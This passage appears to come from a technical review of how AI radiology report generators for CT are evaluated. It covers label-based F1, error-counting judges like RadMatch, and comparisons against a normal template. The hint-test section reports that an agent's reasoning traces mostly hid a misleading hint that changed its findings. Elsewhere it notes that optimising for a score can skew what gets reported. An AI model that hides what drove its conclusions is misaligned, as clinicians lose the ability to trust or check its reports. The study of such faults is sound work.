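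F1 doesn't count correct negatives, so a report that calls everything normal scores 0. But a program can score well by reporting a common finding every time. About 45% of CT-RATE scans contain a nodule, so a program that wrote "lung nodule" in every report would have 45% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 62 for that finding. The nodule scores in *NV-Reason-CT* are 44 for CT-Chat and 69 for the new system.

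### RadAgent's gain over CT-Chat

On the CT-RATE test set, RadAgent's macro-F1 was 5.8 points higher than CT-Chat's, a relative gain of 35.4%. Its micro-F1 was 5.1 points higher, a relative gain of 18.6%. Roschewitz and colleagues print these gains in the text and show the scores themselves in a bar chart, but the scores follow from the gains:

> CT-Chat's macro-F1 = 5.8 ÷ 0.354 = 16.4, so RadAgent's = 16.4 + 5.8 = 22.2
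>
> CT-Chat's micro-F1 = 5.1 ÷ 0.186 = 27.4, so RadAgent's = 27.4 + 5.1 = 32.5

RadAgent therefore scored only about 22 out of 100 on macro-F1 and 32 on micro-F1. CT-Chat's macro-F1 of 16.4 is close to the 18.4 that its developers obtained. If precision and recall were equal, a micro-F1 of 32 would mean that RadAgent left out about two in three of the abnormalities in the reference reports, and that about two in three of those it reported were not in the reference reports.

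RadAgent also did significantly better than CT-Chat on the external scans from Duke, which is evidence that the agent had not just learned the habits of one hospital's reports. But CT-Chat's score on these scans is very low. With a larger language model than usual, it had a macro-F1 of 18.2 and an average recall of 17% on 16 abnormalities, according to *NV-Reason-CT*. An agent could therefore do better than CT-Chat and still miss most of the abnormalities it should report.

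Roschewitz and colleagues also tested RadAgent before reinforcement learning, with the same tools, instructions and checklist. This version already had a higher macro-F1 than CT-Chat on CT-RATE, so part of the gain comes simply from running extra checks. On the Duke scans, however, its micro-F1 was significantly lower than CT-Chat's, so adding tools to a generator can evidently make its reports worse at a new hospital. After training, RadAgent's micro-F1 on these scans was higher than CT-Chat's.

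One of RadAgent's tools may do better than the agent itself on this measure. *NV-Reason-CT* reports a macro-F1 of 26.6, at a cut-off of 0.5, for the fine-tuned CT-CLIP classifier that RadAgent uses. The comparison is rough because the classifier outputs labels directly, while software has to extract the agent's labels from its reports, which can introduce errors. Still, a test of an agent should include its tools' scores on the same scans, to show whether the agent uses them well.

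### Stronger generators in late 2026

RadAgent's starting point was weak by the standards of late 2026. *NV-Reason-CT* describes a model from NVIDIA and several hospitals and universities that gives its language model the whole encoded scan, without CT-Chat's condensing step. The model's reports scored a macro-F1 of 59.2 on CT-RATE. *Decompose and Describe* (2026) presents a system called DeCAD, which scored a macro-F1 of 52.1 and a micro-F1 of 57.6.

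The highest score for a single model, 62.8, comes from Lee, Janizek and Hong (2026), in *Closing the Perception–Report Gap in Chest CT Reporting through Autoregressive Finding Decisions*. Their model outputs yes or no for each of the 18 abnormalities and then writes a report that follows those outputs. The same base model scored 39.3 when trained on the same scans to write the report directly.

Lee and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the direct-report model's image features, and it reached 60.3. The model had encoded most of the abnormalities but left them out of the text. In one case, the features were enough to identify a lung nodule, calcium in the arteries and medical material, but the report described a normal scan. This supports the explanation that a checklist helps an agent by drawing out findings that the generator encodes but doesn't mention.

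| System | Macro-F1 on CT-RATE reports |
|---|---|
| CT-Chat, calculated from Roschewitz and colleagues | 16 |
| RadAgent, calculated from Roschewitz and colleagues | 22 |
| DeCAD, *Decompose and Describe* | 52 |
| *NV-Reason-CT* | 59 |
| Reports copied from training patients, cited by Lee and colleagues | 62 |
| Yes/no answers before the report, Lee and colleagues | 63 |

The copied reports came from a competition entry that uses an image classifier to assess the new scan, then selects an existing report from the training set instead of writing one. The selected report can have the right labels but give the size and lobe of another patient's nodule. The entry scored 61.8, which is within the 95% confidence interval for the best single model (61.4 to 64.0). A system can therefore score in the low sixties and still produce a report that nobody should sign.

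Roschewitz and colleagues compared RadAgent with CT-Chat and with an untrained version of RadAgent. Their results don't show whether the same routine of questions would help a generator that already mentions most of what it encodes. Replacing CT-Chat with one of the stronger models and retraining the agent would test this.

### What the 18 labels leave out

A generator could miss every lung clot, pneumothorax, fracture and aortic aneurysm without losing points, because the test has no labels for them. The test also lacks contrast scans, which hospitals use to look for clots and to assess most abdominal disease.

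*NV-Reason-CT* tested its model for 30 chest findings on scans from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Each test used equal numbers of scans with and without the finding. The model scored 92 for pleural effusion but only 28 for pulmonary embolism, below the 67 it would have scored by answering "yes" every time.

Performance can also fall at a new hospital. The reports in *NV-Reason-CT* had a macro-F1 of 59.2 on CT-RATE and 48.5 on RadChestCT. Part of the drop may come from the labels, because RadChestCT's categories match only 16 of the targets. Part may also come from the text classifier, which cut off 288 reports that were too long for it. When the developers instead read the abnormalities from the list at the end of each report, the score was 51.1, still well below the CT-RATE score.

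The labels also don't distinguish between wrongly denying a finding and leaving it out. If the patient has a nodule, a report with the words "no lung nodule" and one that never mentions nodules both get the label "absent". Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Positive, Negative, or Unmentioned*, counted denials separately on CT-RATE scans. Three earlier generators wrongly denied between 33 and 64 findings per 100 reports. Their own system, ConDiff, had an 18-label F1 of 59.7, close to the best, but still wrongly denied 20.5 findings per 100 reports.

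Finally, the test treats the reference report as the truth. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to relabel 24,434 CT-RATE reports. The new labels agreed with the old ones in 96.4% of cases overall but only 79.4% for lymphadenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes). Radiologists reviewed a sample of 99 lymphadenopathy disagreements and sided with GPT-5.4 in 91. Some of the old labels seem to have counted any mention of small lymph nodes as disease, so a generator that correctly reported no lymphadenopathy could be marked wrong.

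These labelling errors are too small to explain most of the low scores. When Lee and colleagues gave one of their report generators the correct list of abnormalities, its macro-F1 rose from 54 to 96. But Yamagishi and colleagues compared labels only with report text, so both sets of labels omit anything the radiologist missed.

### When the score is also the training target

RadAgent's final test uses the same 18-label F1 score as its training reward. Other developers also optimised for F1. The reward in *NV-Reason-CT* gives most weight to an F1 score over a list of abnormalities, and Lee and colleagues set the weight of each "yes" answer to maximise F1 for that finding.

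The test patients were new, so this isn't leakage, and RadAgent did get better at the 18 labels. But training on a measure favours whatever raises it. An agent with limited time could learn to ask about coronary calcium, which has a label, and neglect rib fractures, which don't. RadAgent's reward also covers other abnormal findings, which should reduce this risk, but the main results include only the 18-label scores. The Duke test doesn't solve this problem either, since it uses the same text classifier and the same kind of label.

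An independent check has to measure something the developers did not train for, and similarity of wording is a poor measure. Lee and colleagues told one version of their model which stock template the radiologist's report followed. The generated reports then matched the references much more closely on every text measure, but macro-F1 barely changed, from 62.39 to 62.41. A radiologist's count of clinically significant errors would be more informative. Corbière and colleagues come closer to this by scoring reports finding by finding, and they also used this score to compare generators with a fixed normal template.

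### Why a positive finding is less reliable where disease is rare

Test results also depend on how common the disease is. *Sensitivity* is another name for recall, and *specificity* is the share of patients without the disease whom the system correctly calls negative. Suppose a system has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% for some finding, and a hospital scans 10,000 patients:

| Patients with the disease | Correct positives | False positives | Chance that a positive is right | F1 |
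|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% | 92 |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% | 77 |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% | 26 |

The system is equally good at telling sick from healthy patients in all three rows. At a prevalence of 10%, two in three of its positive statements are right. At 1%, about six in seven are wrong, because even a low error rate among 9,900 healthy patients produces more false positives than there are correct detections. The F1 score drops from 92 to 26 for the same reason, so a score from a balanced test set, such as the NIH one, can't be compared with one from consecutive patients.

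The chance of a false positive grows with the number of findings a report covers. If a system checks for 18 findings, each with a specificity of 95% and independent errors, a patient with none of them has a 60% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95¹⁸). Real errors are not independent, so the true figure would differ, but a specificity that sounds high for one finding can still produce many wrong reports.

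### How many reports without a critical error are enough

Suppose a hospital wants to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 reports contain a critical error. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no such error in *n* independent reports would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3,000. So if the hospital checks 3,000 reports and finds no critical error, it can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. If it finds one, it needs about 4,750 reports in total to reach the same conclusion.

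The corrected CT-RATE test set has 3,002 volumes from 1,304 patients. It would be just large enough if the volumes were independent, but errors on two volumes from the same examination are not. When counting by patient, even a test with no errors would only show that the error rate is below about 1 in 435.

An error rate for all patients is also a poor measure of how often a system misses a rare disease. To show that a system misses fewer than 1 in 100 lung clots, a hospital would have to test it on about 300 patients with clots and find no misses. If 1% of the hospital's patients have a clot, that would take about 30,000 consecutive scans. Existing test sets are far smaller. The NIH chest test in *NV-Reason-CT* had 43 positive scans for pulmonary embolism and 28 for pneumothorax. If a system found 25 of the 28 cases of pneumothorax, its true sensitivity could plausibly be between 73% and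 96%.

### What a local test set should contain

No public dataset can replace a test at the hospital that plans to use the system. The local test set should have two parts. The first is a run of consecutive patients from the scanners and departments where the system will work, including contrast scans if doctors will use it on those. Disease is as common in this group as in practice, so the rate of false alarms is realistic. The second is a set of scans chosen because they show rare, dangerous findings, with enough examples of each to measure how often the system misses it. The hospital should report results for the two parts separately, because disease is far more common in the second part than in practice.

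Several other requirements follow from the same evidence:

- No patient should appear in the training data of the agent or any of its tools, and each patient should count once in the statistics.
- At least two radiologists should read the scans for the most dangerous findings without seeing the AI's report, since the routine report may have missed some of them.
- The set should include scans that the system ought to reject or flag, such as incomplete examinations and the wrong body part. The head scans in CT-RATE's test set show how easily these get through.
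- The hospital should choose any cut-offs on separate scans, then fix the versions of the model and tools before the test begins.

The hospital also needs to hold back some of these scans. If it uses them all to compare products and adjust settings, it will have no independent test when the supplier updates the software.

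## Finding-by-finding comparison with radiologists' reports

The 18-label score does not cover lung clots, kidney stones or tumour size. A finding-by-finding comparison covers everything the radiologist wrote. Software splits the draft and the reference report into single findings, pairs those that describe the same thing, and estimates how much each difference would matter to the patient. RadMatch, built by Corbière and colleagues at the Paris company Raidium, is one of the few such methods tested in detail on CT. In that test, most CT report generators made more significant errors than a fixed text that describes every patient as normal.

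### Why shared words are a poor measure

The oldest scores for generated text count shared words. BLEU counts the short word sequences that a draft has in common with the reference, and ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both. Neither takes account of meaning. Suppose the reference is "There is a small pleural effusion on the left":

| Draft (invented) | Words also in the reference | Correct? |
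|---|---|---|
| There is a small pleural effusion on the right | 8 of 9 | No, wrong side |
| There is no pleural effusion on the left | 7 of 8 | No, reversed |
| Small amount of fluid in the left pleural space | 4 of 9 | Yes |

The two dangerous drafts score far better than the correct one. The same happens with whole reports. On the CT-RATE chest scans, a fixed normal report had the highest ROUGE-L score, 0.448, while NV-Reason-CT, the model with the fewest significant errors, scored only 0.250. Many CT-RATE reports use the same stock sentences about normal organs, so a text can match most of the words without mentioning any disease.

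### Language models as judges

Newer methods give both reports to a language model, which lists the matches and the errors. It can recognise that "fluid in the left pleural space" describes an effusion. The score depends on what the developers tell the model to count.

GREEN, a scoring method for chest X-ray reports, divides the number of matching findings by the number of matches plus significant errors. Roschewitz and colleagues tried it on chest CT and found that it favours long reports. In their example, the reference report contains many normal statements and two abnormal findings, fluid around both lungs and tiny kidney stones. A draft that repeated the normal statements, denied the fluid and omitted the stones scored 0.88, while a two-sentence draft that correctly reported the fluid scored 0.22. Seven matches and one error would give 0.88, and two matches and seven errors would give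 0.22, so omitting a routine normal statement seems to have lowered the score as much as missing a disease. Because GREEN favours long reports, Roschewitz and colleagues used the 18-label score for RadAgent.

Length bias is a bigger problem when developers train a report generator to maximise the score. Corbière and colleagues cite a chest X-ray project that used GREEN as a training reward and produced reports up to 2.5 times longer, mostly because of repetition.

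CRIMSON avoids this problem by ignoring normal findings and weighting abnormal ones by urgency. A perfect report scores 1. If the patient has a disease that matters, a report with no abnormal findings scores 0, and a report whose errors outweigh its correct findings scores below 0. For example, a chest X-ray might show a collapsed lung that needs immediate treatment (weight 1) and a nodule (0.5). A draft that includes the nodule, omits the collapse and adds a consolidation that isn't there (0.5) scores (0.5 − 0.5) ÷ 1.5 = 0, the same as a report with no abnormal findings. Baharoon and colleagues wrote the urgency rules for chest X-rays and state that other types of scan need their own.

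### How RadMatch compares two reports

RadMatch works in five steps:

1. A language model splits each report into single findings. For each one, it records whether the finding is normal, which side it is on, any measurement, any change since an earlier scan, and its urgency.
2. The language model pairs findings that concern the same organ and the same abnormality. "Left effusion" can pair with "right effusion", and "edema" with "no edema", so each disagreement counts once. Unpaired findings count as omissions or unsupported findings.
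3. Fixed rules and the language model compare ten attributes of each pair: status (normal or abnormal), location, side, extent, severity, appearance, diagnosis, certainty, change over time and measurements. A difference is major if it would change the patient's care.
4. Each error takes the urgency of the most urgent finding involved. The tiers are critical, urgent, notable and routine.
5. The software counts the errors above the routine tier. This is the number of significant errors.

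The tiers follow written rules. On CT, a 4 mm lung nodule is routine because guidelines require no follow-up, while a 6 mm nodule is notable. The tier also depends on the reason for the scan. "No pneumothorax" is critical after an injury but routine in a screening examination.

Corbière and colleagues illustrate the method with a patient whose doctor wants to rule out a pulmonary embolism:

| Reference report | Draft | Result | Urgency | Significant error? |
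|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pulmonary embolism | Not mentioned | Omission | Critical | Yes |
| Moderate pulmonary edema | No pulmonary edema | Reversed status | Urgent | Yes |
| Not mentioned | Right middle lobe pneumonia | Unsupported finding | Urgent | Yes |
| Moderate effusions on both sides | Small right and moderate left effusions | Minor difference | Notable | No |
| Mildly enlarged heart | Mildly enlarged heart | Correct | Notable | No |
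| Stable wear of the thoracic spine | Worsening wear | Wrong comparison | Routine | No |

The draft has three significant errors. If the doctor had ordered the scan as a routine check, the missing statement about embolism would not count, and the total would be two.

### Radiologists disagree about which errors matter

Corbière and colleagues tested whether RadMatch's counts match radiologists' judgment on CT. They used the 300 CT reports described earlier, in which the language model Claude Opus 4.8 had planted errors, and released them as a public test set called MetricEval-BodyCT. Two radiologists read each report, and they called only 29% of the 1,582 logged errors significant.

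Unsupported findings made up 57% of the logged errors, and the radiologists judged 71% of these insignificant. An extra finding is often harmless, such as a cyst. The radiologists logged only three errors in 32 readings of reports that Claude had reworded without planting errors, so they were not logging every change of wording.

The usual measure of agreement in this field is *Kendall's tau*. Take any two reports and ask which has more errors. If both radiologists choose the same report, the pair is concordant, and if they choose different ones, it is discordant. Without ties, the formula is:

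> tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) ÷ all pairs

A tau of 1 means that the two radiologists always agree on the order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means that they always disagree. The calculation corrects for ties. The radiologists mostly agreed on the errors but agreed much less on which ones were significant. Their tau was 0.69 for all errors and 0.40 for significant errors. Without ties, these values would mean that they put about 85% of pairs in the same order by total errors and 70% by significant errors.

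| Agreement with radiologists on CT reports (tau) | Significant errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|
| Another radiologist | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| RadMatch | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| One direct question to the same language model | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| CRIMSON | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| GREEN | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| BLEU | 0.01 | 0.02 |

RadMatch's 0.45 does not show that it is a better judge than a radiologist. If each radiologist's count varies somewhat at random, a program whose counts are close to the average can agree with each radiologist more than the radiologists agree with each other. The two confidence intervals also overlap.

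The third row shows the result of asking the same language model how many significant errors a draft contains. This worked about as well as RadMatch for significant errors and better for all errors combined. But the model's answers followed the number of insignificant errors (0.46) as closely as the number of significant ones (0.42), whereas RadMatch's count followed significant errors (0.45) much more closely than insignificant ones (0.17). RadMatch also stores the findings behind each error, so a radiologist can check the count.

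Only 9% of the logged errors in the test set were omissions, which are the most common significant errors of most CT generators. RadMatch's total barely correlated with the number of omissions per report (0.08), although the radiologists agreed well on that number (0.66). A total is not meant to isolate one type of error, but the test still provides little evidence of how well RadMatch counts omissions.

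The ranking of the methods also depends on the test. Bologna and colleagues compared GREEN and CRIMSON on reports from nine types of imaging. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, GREEN's tau was 0.42 and CRIMSON's 0.22, the reverse of their order on MetricEval-BodyCT. They also found that language-model judges tend to miscount errors such as omissions.

RadMatch has had one outside test, on chest X-ray reports. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?*, compared it with a cheaper method of their own and several others. RadMatch agreed best with radiologists on significant errors, with a tau of 0.49 in both test collections. Counting the findings in the two reports being compared, without checking whether any were correct, still gave a tau of 0.29 and 0.26 with the total number of errors, because longer reports offer more opportunities for error. Part of any method's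 apparent agreement may therefore come from report length.

RadMatch scores also depend on the sampling settings and the language model. When Huang and colleagues ran RadMatch five times with random sampling switched on, only 10% of report pairs got the same score every time. At a temperature of 0, the setting used for the CT results, 82% did. On the altered CT reports, seven capable models produced averages from 2.2 to 2.9 errors of any kind per report. Two scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same version of RadMatch, with the same language model and settings.

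### Radiologists' audit of RadMatch's decisions

The altered reports were edited copies of real ones, and reports from a generator can contain other kinds of errors. Corbière and colleagues therefore had three radiologists review RadMatch's decisions on 60 cases, most of them with drafts from report generators. The cases were 24 chest CT scans, 24 abdominal CT scans and 12 chest X-rays, with 1,091 decisions in total.

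The radiologists confirmed 98.5% of the matches and 93.6% of the errors RadMatch had counted. They disagreed with RadMatch more often about which errors were significant. Of 100 errors that RadMatch had called significant, they kept 75, lowered 21 to insignificant and rejected four altogether. They also raised ten errors from insignificant to significant and added three that RadMatch had missed. The corrected total was 88, so RadMatch had overcounted significant errors by about 14%. It did worse on abdominal CT, where the radiologists kept 43 of 61 significant errors, than on chest CT, where they kept 23 of 28.

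These rates are probably somewhat too high. The radiologists saw RadMatch's decision before they made their own, which makes it easier to agree. Only one radiologist reviewed each case, and a second might have disagreed about what counts as significant.

### CT generators against a fixed normal report

A count such as "two significant errors per report" needs a baseline for comparison. Many radiologists start from a *normal template*, a standard text that describes every organ as normal, and edit it where the scan shows something else. In principle, a generated draft has to be better than this template to be worth using. Corbière and colleagues built a template for each collection of scans from the normal reports in its training data. They used the same text for every patient, so it contains no information from the patient's scan.

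They then scored 13 CT models on four public collections. Not every model ran on every collection, which left 41 runs. The model made statistically more significant errors than the template in 38 runs, was level with it in one, and did better in two.

| Test scans | Template's significant errors per report | Lowest count for any model |
|---|---|---|
| CT-RATE, chest, 1,549 scans | 2.11 | 1.67 (NV-Reason-CT) |
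| CTRG-Chest, chest, 362 scans | 2.39 | 2.63 (CT-Chat) |
| Merlin-CT, abdomen, 5,125 scans | 5.34 | 5.38 (nnFoundationViT) |
| AMOS-MM, abdomen and pelvis, 399 scans | 2.41 | 2.79 (NV-Reason-CT) |

nnFoundationViT was the other model that beat the template, with 1.91 errors per report on CT-RATE. It combines a general 3D image encoder with a language model. CT-Chat, which writes RadAgent's first draft, was slightly worse than the template on CT-RATE, with 2.24 errors per report.

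The template does so well because it adds almost no unsupported findings. On Merlin-CT, it missed or contradicted 5.34 significant findings per report and added no unsupported ones. nnFoundationViT missed or contradicted 1.27 fewer (4.07), but it also made 1.31 unsupported or wrong claims per report, which cancelled the gain. NV-Reason-CT did better than the template on CT-RATE because it found 38% of the significant findings and made only 0.38 unsupported or wrong claims per report. No other model found a larger share of the significant findings on any of the four collections.

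Both models that beat the template had trained on scans from the hospital that supplied CT-RATE. The template did better in all 27 runs where the model had not trained on data from the collection being tested. NV-Reason-CT, the best model on CT-RATE, made 2.67 errors per report on CTRG-Chest, compared with 2.39 for the template. CTRG-Chest is unusually hard because it has only reduced-quality images and machine-translated reports. On AMOS-MM, both versions of the HoloCT model made at least one more significant error per report than the template, even though they had trained on 315 of the 399 test scans.

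The 18-label F1 score does not count correct negatives, so it ranks the template last, while RadMatch ranks it third of 12 on CT-RATE. A hospital that looked only at F1 could buy a generator that gives its radiologists worse starting text than they have now.

The template is still unsafe, because on abdominal CT it leaves more than five significant errors for the radiologist to correct. Outperforming it is therefore a low standard for a generator, and NV-Reason-CT's 1.67 errors per report would be unacceptable without a careful check by a radiologist.

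### Errors typical of particular models

Some models repeat common findings with little regard to the scan. On CT-RATE, CT-Chat reported atelectasis (partly collapsed lung tissue) in 57% of the patients whose reference report mentioned it and in 49% of those whose reference did not. Its claims about emphysema and lung nodules were just as uninformative:

| Share of CT-Chat's reports that state the finding | Reference has it | Reference does not |
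|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 57% | 49% |
| Emphysema | 65% | 58% |
| Lung nodules | 64% | 60% |

NV-Reason-CT reported atelectasis in 47% of patients who had it and 11% of those who didn't. If a quarter of patients have atelectasis, a positive report from CT-Chat raises the probability that a patient has it from 25% to only 28%, while one from NV-Reason-CT raises it to 59%.

Merlin, a model for abdominal CT, reported a hysterectomy (removal of the uterus) in 84% of the Merlin-CT scans, including 86% of those whose reference report described a prostate. A radiologist would notice this error at once in a man, but a false surgical history in a woman's record could remain there and mislead the next doctor.

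More than 90% of Merlin's unsupported significant claims were false statements that an organ had been removed. RadMatch treats organ removal as notable, so it counts each of these statements as a full error. Without them, Merlin's total on Merlin-CT would fall from 6.50 to about 5.1 errors per report, slightly below the template's 5.34, so its poor result on that dataset depends on this rule. On AMOS-MM, Merlin would still make slightly more errors than the template.

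Drafts also leave out sizes, which often determine what happens next. For the findings that NV-Reason-CT matched on abdominal scans from Merlin-CT, radiologists had given 1,852 sizes, and the model stated 13 of them. nnFoundationViT usually gave a size, but only 58% of its sizes were right. If a draft correctly mentions a kidney mass but omits its diameter, the radiologist still has to find the mass and measure it.

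### Chest X-ray models do better

Results from chest X-rays overstate how well models report on CT. Corbière and colleagues also tested ten chest X-ray models on three collections, and six of the 30 runs beat the template. Three of those six were on MIMIC-CXR, a large American collection from emergency and hospital patients. The best model there, CheXagent-2, made 2.08 significant errors per report, compared with 2.53 for the template.

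The best X-ray models also found more of the significant findings in radiologists' reports, with 49% on MIMIC-CXR and 60% on IU-Xray, a collection of mostly normal images. The highest figure on CT was 38%, or 25% if CT-RATE is excluded. X-ray models have larger public collections to train on and interpret only a flat image, while a CT model has to condense a whole volume. X-ray reports also contain fewer measurements to get wrong.

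### How well the CT result holds up

Any score that relies on a reference report may count some real findings as "unsupported". In one CT-RATE case, NV-Reason-CT described a catheter running from the esophagus into the stomach. The reference report did not mention a catheter, so RadMatch counted a significant error. But the patient had a breathing tube, and such patients often have a feeding tube as well, so the radiologist may have seen the catheter and left it out.

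Corbière and colleagues calculated how common such cases would have to be to change the result. The best model would tie with the template on CTRG-Chest if 43% of the model's unsupported significant claims were harmless, and on AMOS-MM if 69% were. If the claims were real findings that the radiologist had left out, about half those shares would be enough, because the template would have missed them too. Finding the true share would require rereading the scans. On Merlin-CT, 3% would be enough, so the best model and the template are effectively tied there.

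RadMatch's tendency to overstate significance is a more serious concern. If it inflated every kind of error equally, the ranking would stay the same. But radiologists considered most of the added findings in the altered reports harmless, so RadMatch may be too hard on models that add findings. Corbière and colleagues tested this by changing the weight of unsupported claims relative to missed findings:

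| Weight of an unsupported claim | Runs that beat the template, of 41 |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 7 |
| 1 (the published result) | 2 |
| 2 | 1 |

How many runs beat the template therefore depends on the weight given to false findings, which is a value judgment. A hospital that considers false findings easy to delete could reasonably choose a weight below 1. But even at a weight of 0.25, 28 of the 41 runs fail to beat the template. Seven runs would lose at any weight, because in those runs the model misses at least as much as the template does.

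Raidium also has a commercial interest in the comparison, since it develops its own CT models. One of them, Jolia, was tested and did worse than the template on both abdominal collections (5.34 against 5.76, and 2.41 against 3.21), which makes deliberate favouritism less likely. The company has released RadMatch's code and the altered reports so that others can repeat the work, but the only outside test so far covers chest X-ray.

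The error count also doesn't measure how much work a draft makes for the radiologist. A false finding that a radiologist can delete in two seconds counts the same as one that makes the radiologist go back through 200 slices. A draft with more errors than the template could still save time if its correct findings save more work than its false ones create. Corbière and colleagues accept this and name an experiment with radiologists as the next step.

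The benchmark also lacks a score for a second radiologist's independent reports on the same scans, so it is unclear how much of NV-Reason-CT's score of 1.67 reflects model errors and how much ordinary differences between radiologists.

### What is still unknown about agents

None of the 13 CT models was a tool-using agent. The result applies to RadAgent only indirectly, through CT-Chat.

On CT-RATE, CT-Chat makes only 0.13 more significant errors per report than the template, so RadAgent would need a small improvement over CT-Chat to match the template. RadAgent's extra questions probably recover some findings that CT-Chat's draft missed, but each question could also add a false finding. RadAgent's F1 gain over CT-Chat does not show which effect is larger when errors are weighted by urgency.

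Testing this would take little compute. RadMatch took about four seconds per pair of CT reports when running 32 comparisons in parallel on two consumer graphics cards. At that speed, it could score RadAgent's reports on all 1,549 CT-RATE test scans in about two hours.

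## Stress tests of the generator and of the steps it records

Test scores average over ordinary requests and scans, so they can hide rare faults. If 1% of a hospital's scans reach the software with a fault that makes every affected patient's report wrong, the overall error rate rises by at most one percentage point. A stress test creates the fault on purpose, keeps everything else the same and measures how the report changes. RadAgent's developers ran one such test by adding a misleading suggestion to the request.

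### The hint test

Roschewitz and colleagues drew 1,000 scans at random from the CT-RATE test set and picked one disease for each. They ran every scan with a plain request, with a true hint about the disease, and with a false hint. For a scan without calcium in the artery walls, the request with the false hint ended with "Hint: I think the scan shows arterial wall calcification."

*Robustness* is the share of originally correct answers that survive the false hint. If *t* is the truth, *a* the answer without a hint and *b* the answer with the false hint, then:

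> R = P(b = t | a = t)

*Faithfulness* covers both kinds of hint. It is the share of hint-driven changes in which the report or the trace acknowledges the hint. If *c* is the answer with a hint, *h* is what the hint suggests, and *m* is 1 when the text mentions the hint as a source, then:

> F = P(m = 1 | c ≠ a and c = h)

Here are ten invented scans:

| Number of scans | No hint | False hint | True hint |
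|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Right | Right | Right |
| 2 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 1 | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| 1 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Eight answers were right without a hint, and six of them stayed right with the false hint, so robustness is 6 ÷ 8 = 75%. The hints changed three answers, two for the worse and one for the better. If the hint appears in the trace for one of those three cases, faithfulness is 1 ÷ 3 = 33%.

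Robustness, the share of correct answers a model kept after a false hint, was 83.7% for RadAgent and 58.9% for CT-Chat.

Robustness does not measure how well a system reads scans. A system that always returned the same normal report would score 100%. Each system's score also covers only the scans it initially got right, so the two figures come from different sets of cases.

Roschewitz and colleagues attribute RadAgent's advantage to the tool outputs, which can show that a hint is unsupported. The hint goes to the language model that directs the tools and reaches CT-Chat only if that model repeats it in a tool call, which may be a simpler explanation for the advantage. Counting the tool calls that contained the hint would show how much this matters.

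### What 37% faithfulness means for a doctor

RadAgent's faithfulness was 37.0% and CT-Chat's was 0.0%. CT-Chat scored zero partly because it produces only a report, with no trace in which to mention a hint.

The published details allow a rough count of RadAgent's hint-driven changes. Roschewitz and colleagues used one language model to label the changes and another to recheck a sample, which included 61 labelled as mentioning the hint. The sampling rule implies that these were all the changes with that label. If so, there were about 165 hint-driven changes in total, and about 104 did not mention the hint. With so few cases, the true share that mention the hint could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 44%.

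A doctor who searched the traces for signs of the hint would therefore miss most of the answers that the hint had changed. In those cases, the trace reads as if the finding came from the scan.

Roschewitz and colleagues treat 37.0% as an upper bound because the labels contain errors. The two language models agreed on 91% of the RadAgent cases they both labelled. The labelling rule was also generous, accepting sentences such as "The user suggests bronchiectasis, which is consistent with the findings", which mentions the hint but presents the scan as independent support for it.

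Chance, by contrast, lowers the measured faithfulness. RadAgent's answers vary from run to run, so some would have changed without any hint, and the test had no second run without hints to show how many. If 40 of the 165 changes were due to chance and none of those traces mentioned the hint, faithfulness for the remaining 125 would be 49%. Counting chance changes as effects of the hint also makes RadAgent look less robust than it is.

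### When a referring doctor's suspicion should change the report

Every request form contains something like a hint, and radiologists are right to use it. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), a company's account of its own drafting model, gives an example from a plain X-ray. Three general-purpose models mistook metastases in both lungs for pneumonia or COVID-19, but two of them identified the metastases when they also received the patient's history.

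A good report should take the patient's history into account, because the same CT finding can make a diagnosis much more probable in one patient than in another. Suppose a pattern on CT is three times as common in patients with lung metastases as in patients without them. If 5% of patients have metastases, seeing the pattern raises the probability to 14%. If a known cancer has already raised the starting probability to 40%, the same pattern raises it to 67%.

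The patient's history should have much less effect on whether the report describes a finding that is plainly visible or plainly absent. A suspicion of pleural effusion is a reason to look carefully for fluid and report whether it is present, but it doesn't change what the scan shows. The hint test mostly concerns statements about such findings.

A report that follows the request too closely also misleads the doctor who wrote the request. If the doctor suspects an effusion and the software repeats the suspicion as a finding, the doctor takes the report as independent confirmation. A hospital could measure the request's influence by running the software on its own scans with and without the request text and having radiologists check every finding that changes.

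### What a trace can establish

A trace combines a software log with reasoning that the language model writes between tool calls. The log records each call, including the question and the tool's reply, and is as reliable as any other computer record. The reasoning is generated text and can leave out factors that influenced the answer.

The log is useful for safety because a radiologist can use it to trace a finding to its source and to spot statements that have no source. *MIRROR* (Nagarajan and Venkatapathy, 2026) describes a chest X-ray system whose findings can be checked against a classifier's probabilities, but one of its reports gave a heart-to-chest ratio that the system had never measured. Software could flag such a statement by checking whether a matching tool output exists.

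Researchers can also use the log to find omissions in reports. In *Decompose and Describe*, five models scored 6.9 to 25.0 macro-F1 points higher on CT-RATE when answering direct questions than when writing reports. If the log keeps the answers, a program can list every finding that a tool marked as present but the report left out. Separate answers are also easier to test. *Decoupling Perception from Generation for Agentic 3D CT Report Generation* (2026) proposes a chest CT agent in which one model answers each visual question and another edits the report, so researchers can score the visual answers separately from the report.

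But a log does not show that a tool's output caused the conclusion. The agent may have settled on a diagnosis from the request and then called a tool whose output happened to agree. Researchers can test this by changing the recorded step and checking whether the report changes too.

Lee and colleagues altered the yes/no answers that their chest CT model gives before it writes a report. When they changed one answer from no to yes without changing the scan, the report stated the finding in 92% of cases. When they changed a yes to a no, 5.4% of reports still stated it. The answers clearly control the text even when they are wrong, so a trace can be faithful to the system's decisions and still lead to a false report. Roschewitz and colleagues did not alter RadAgent's tool outputs in this way.

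### Whether the answers depend on the scan

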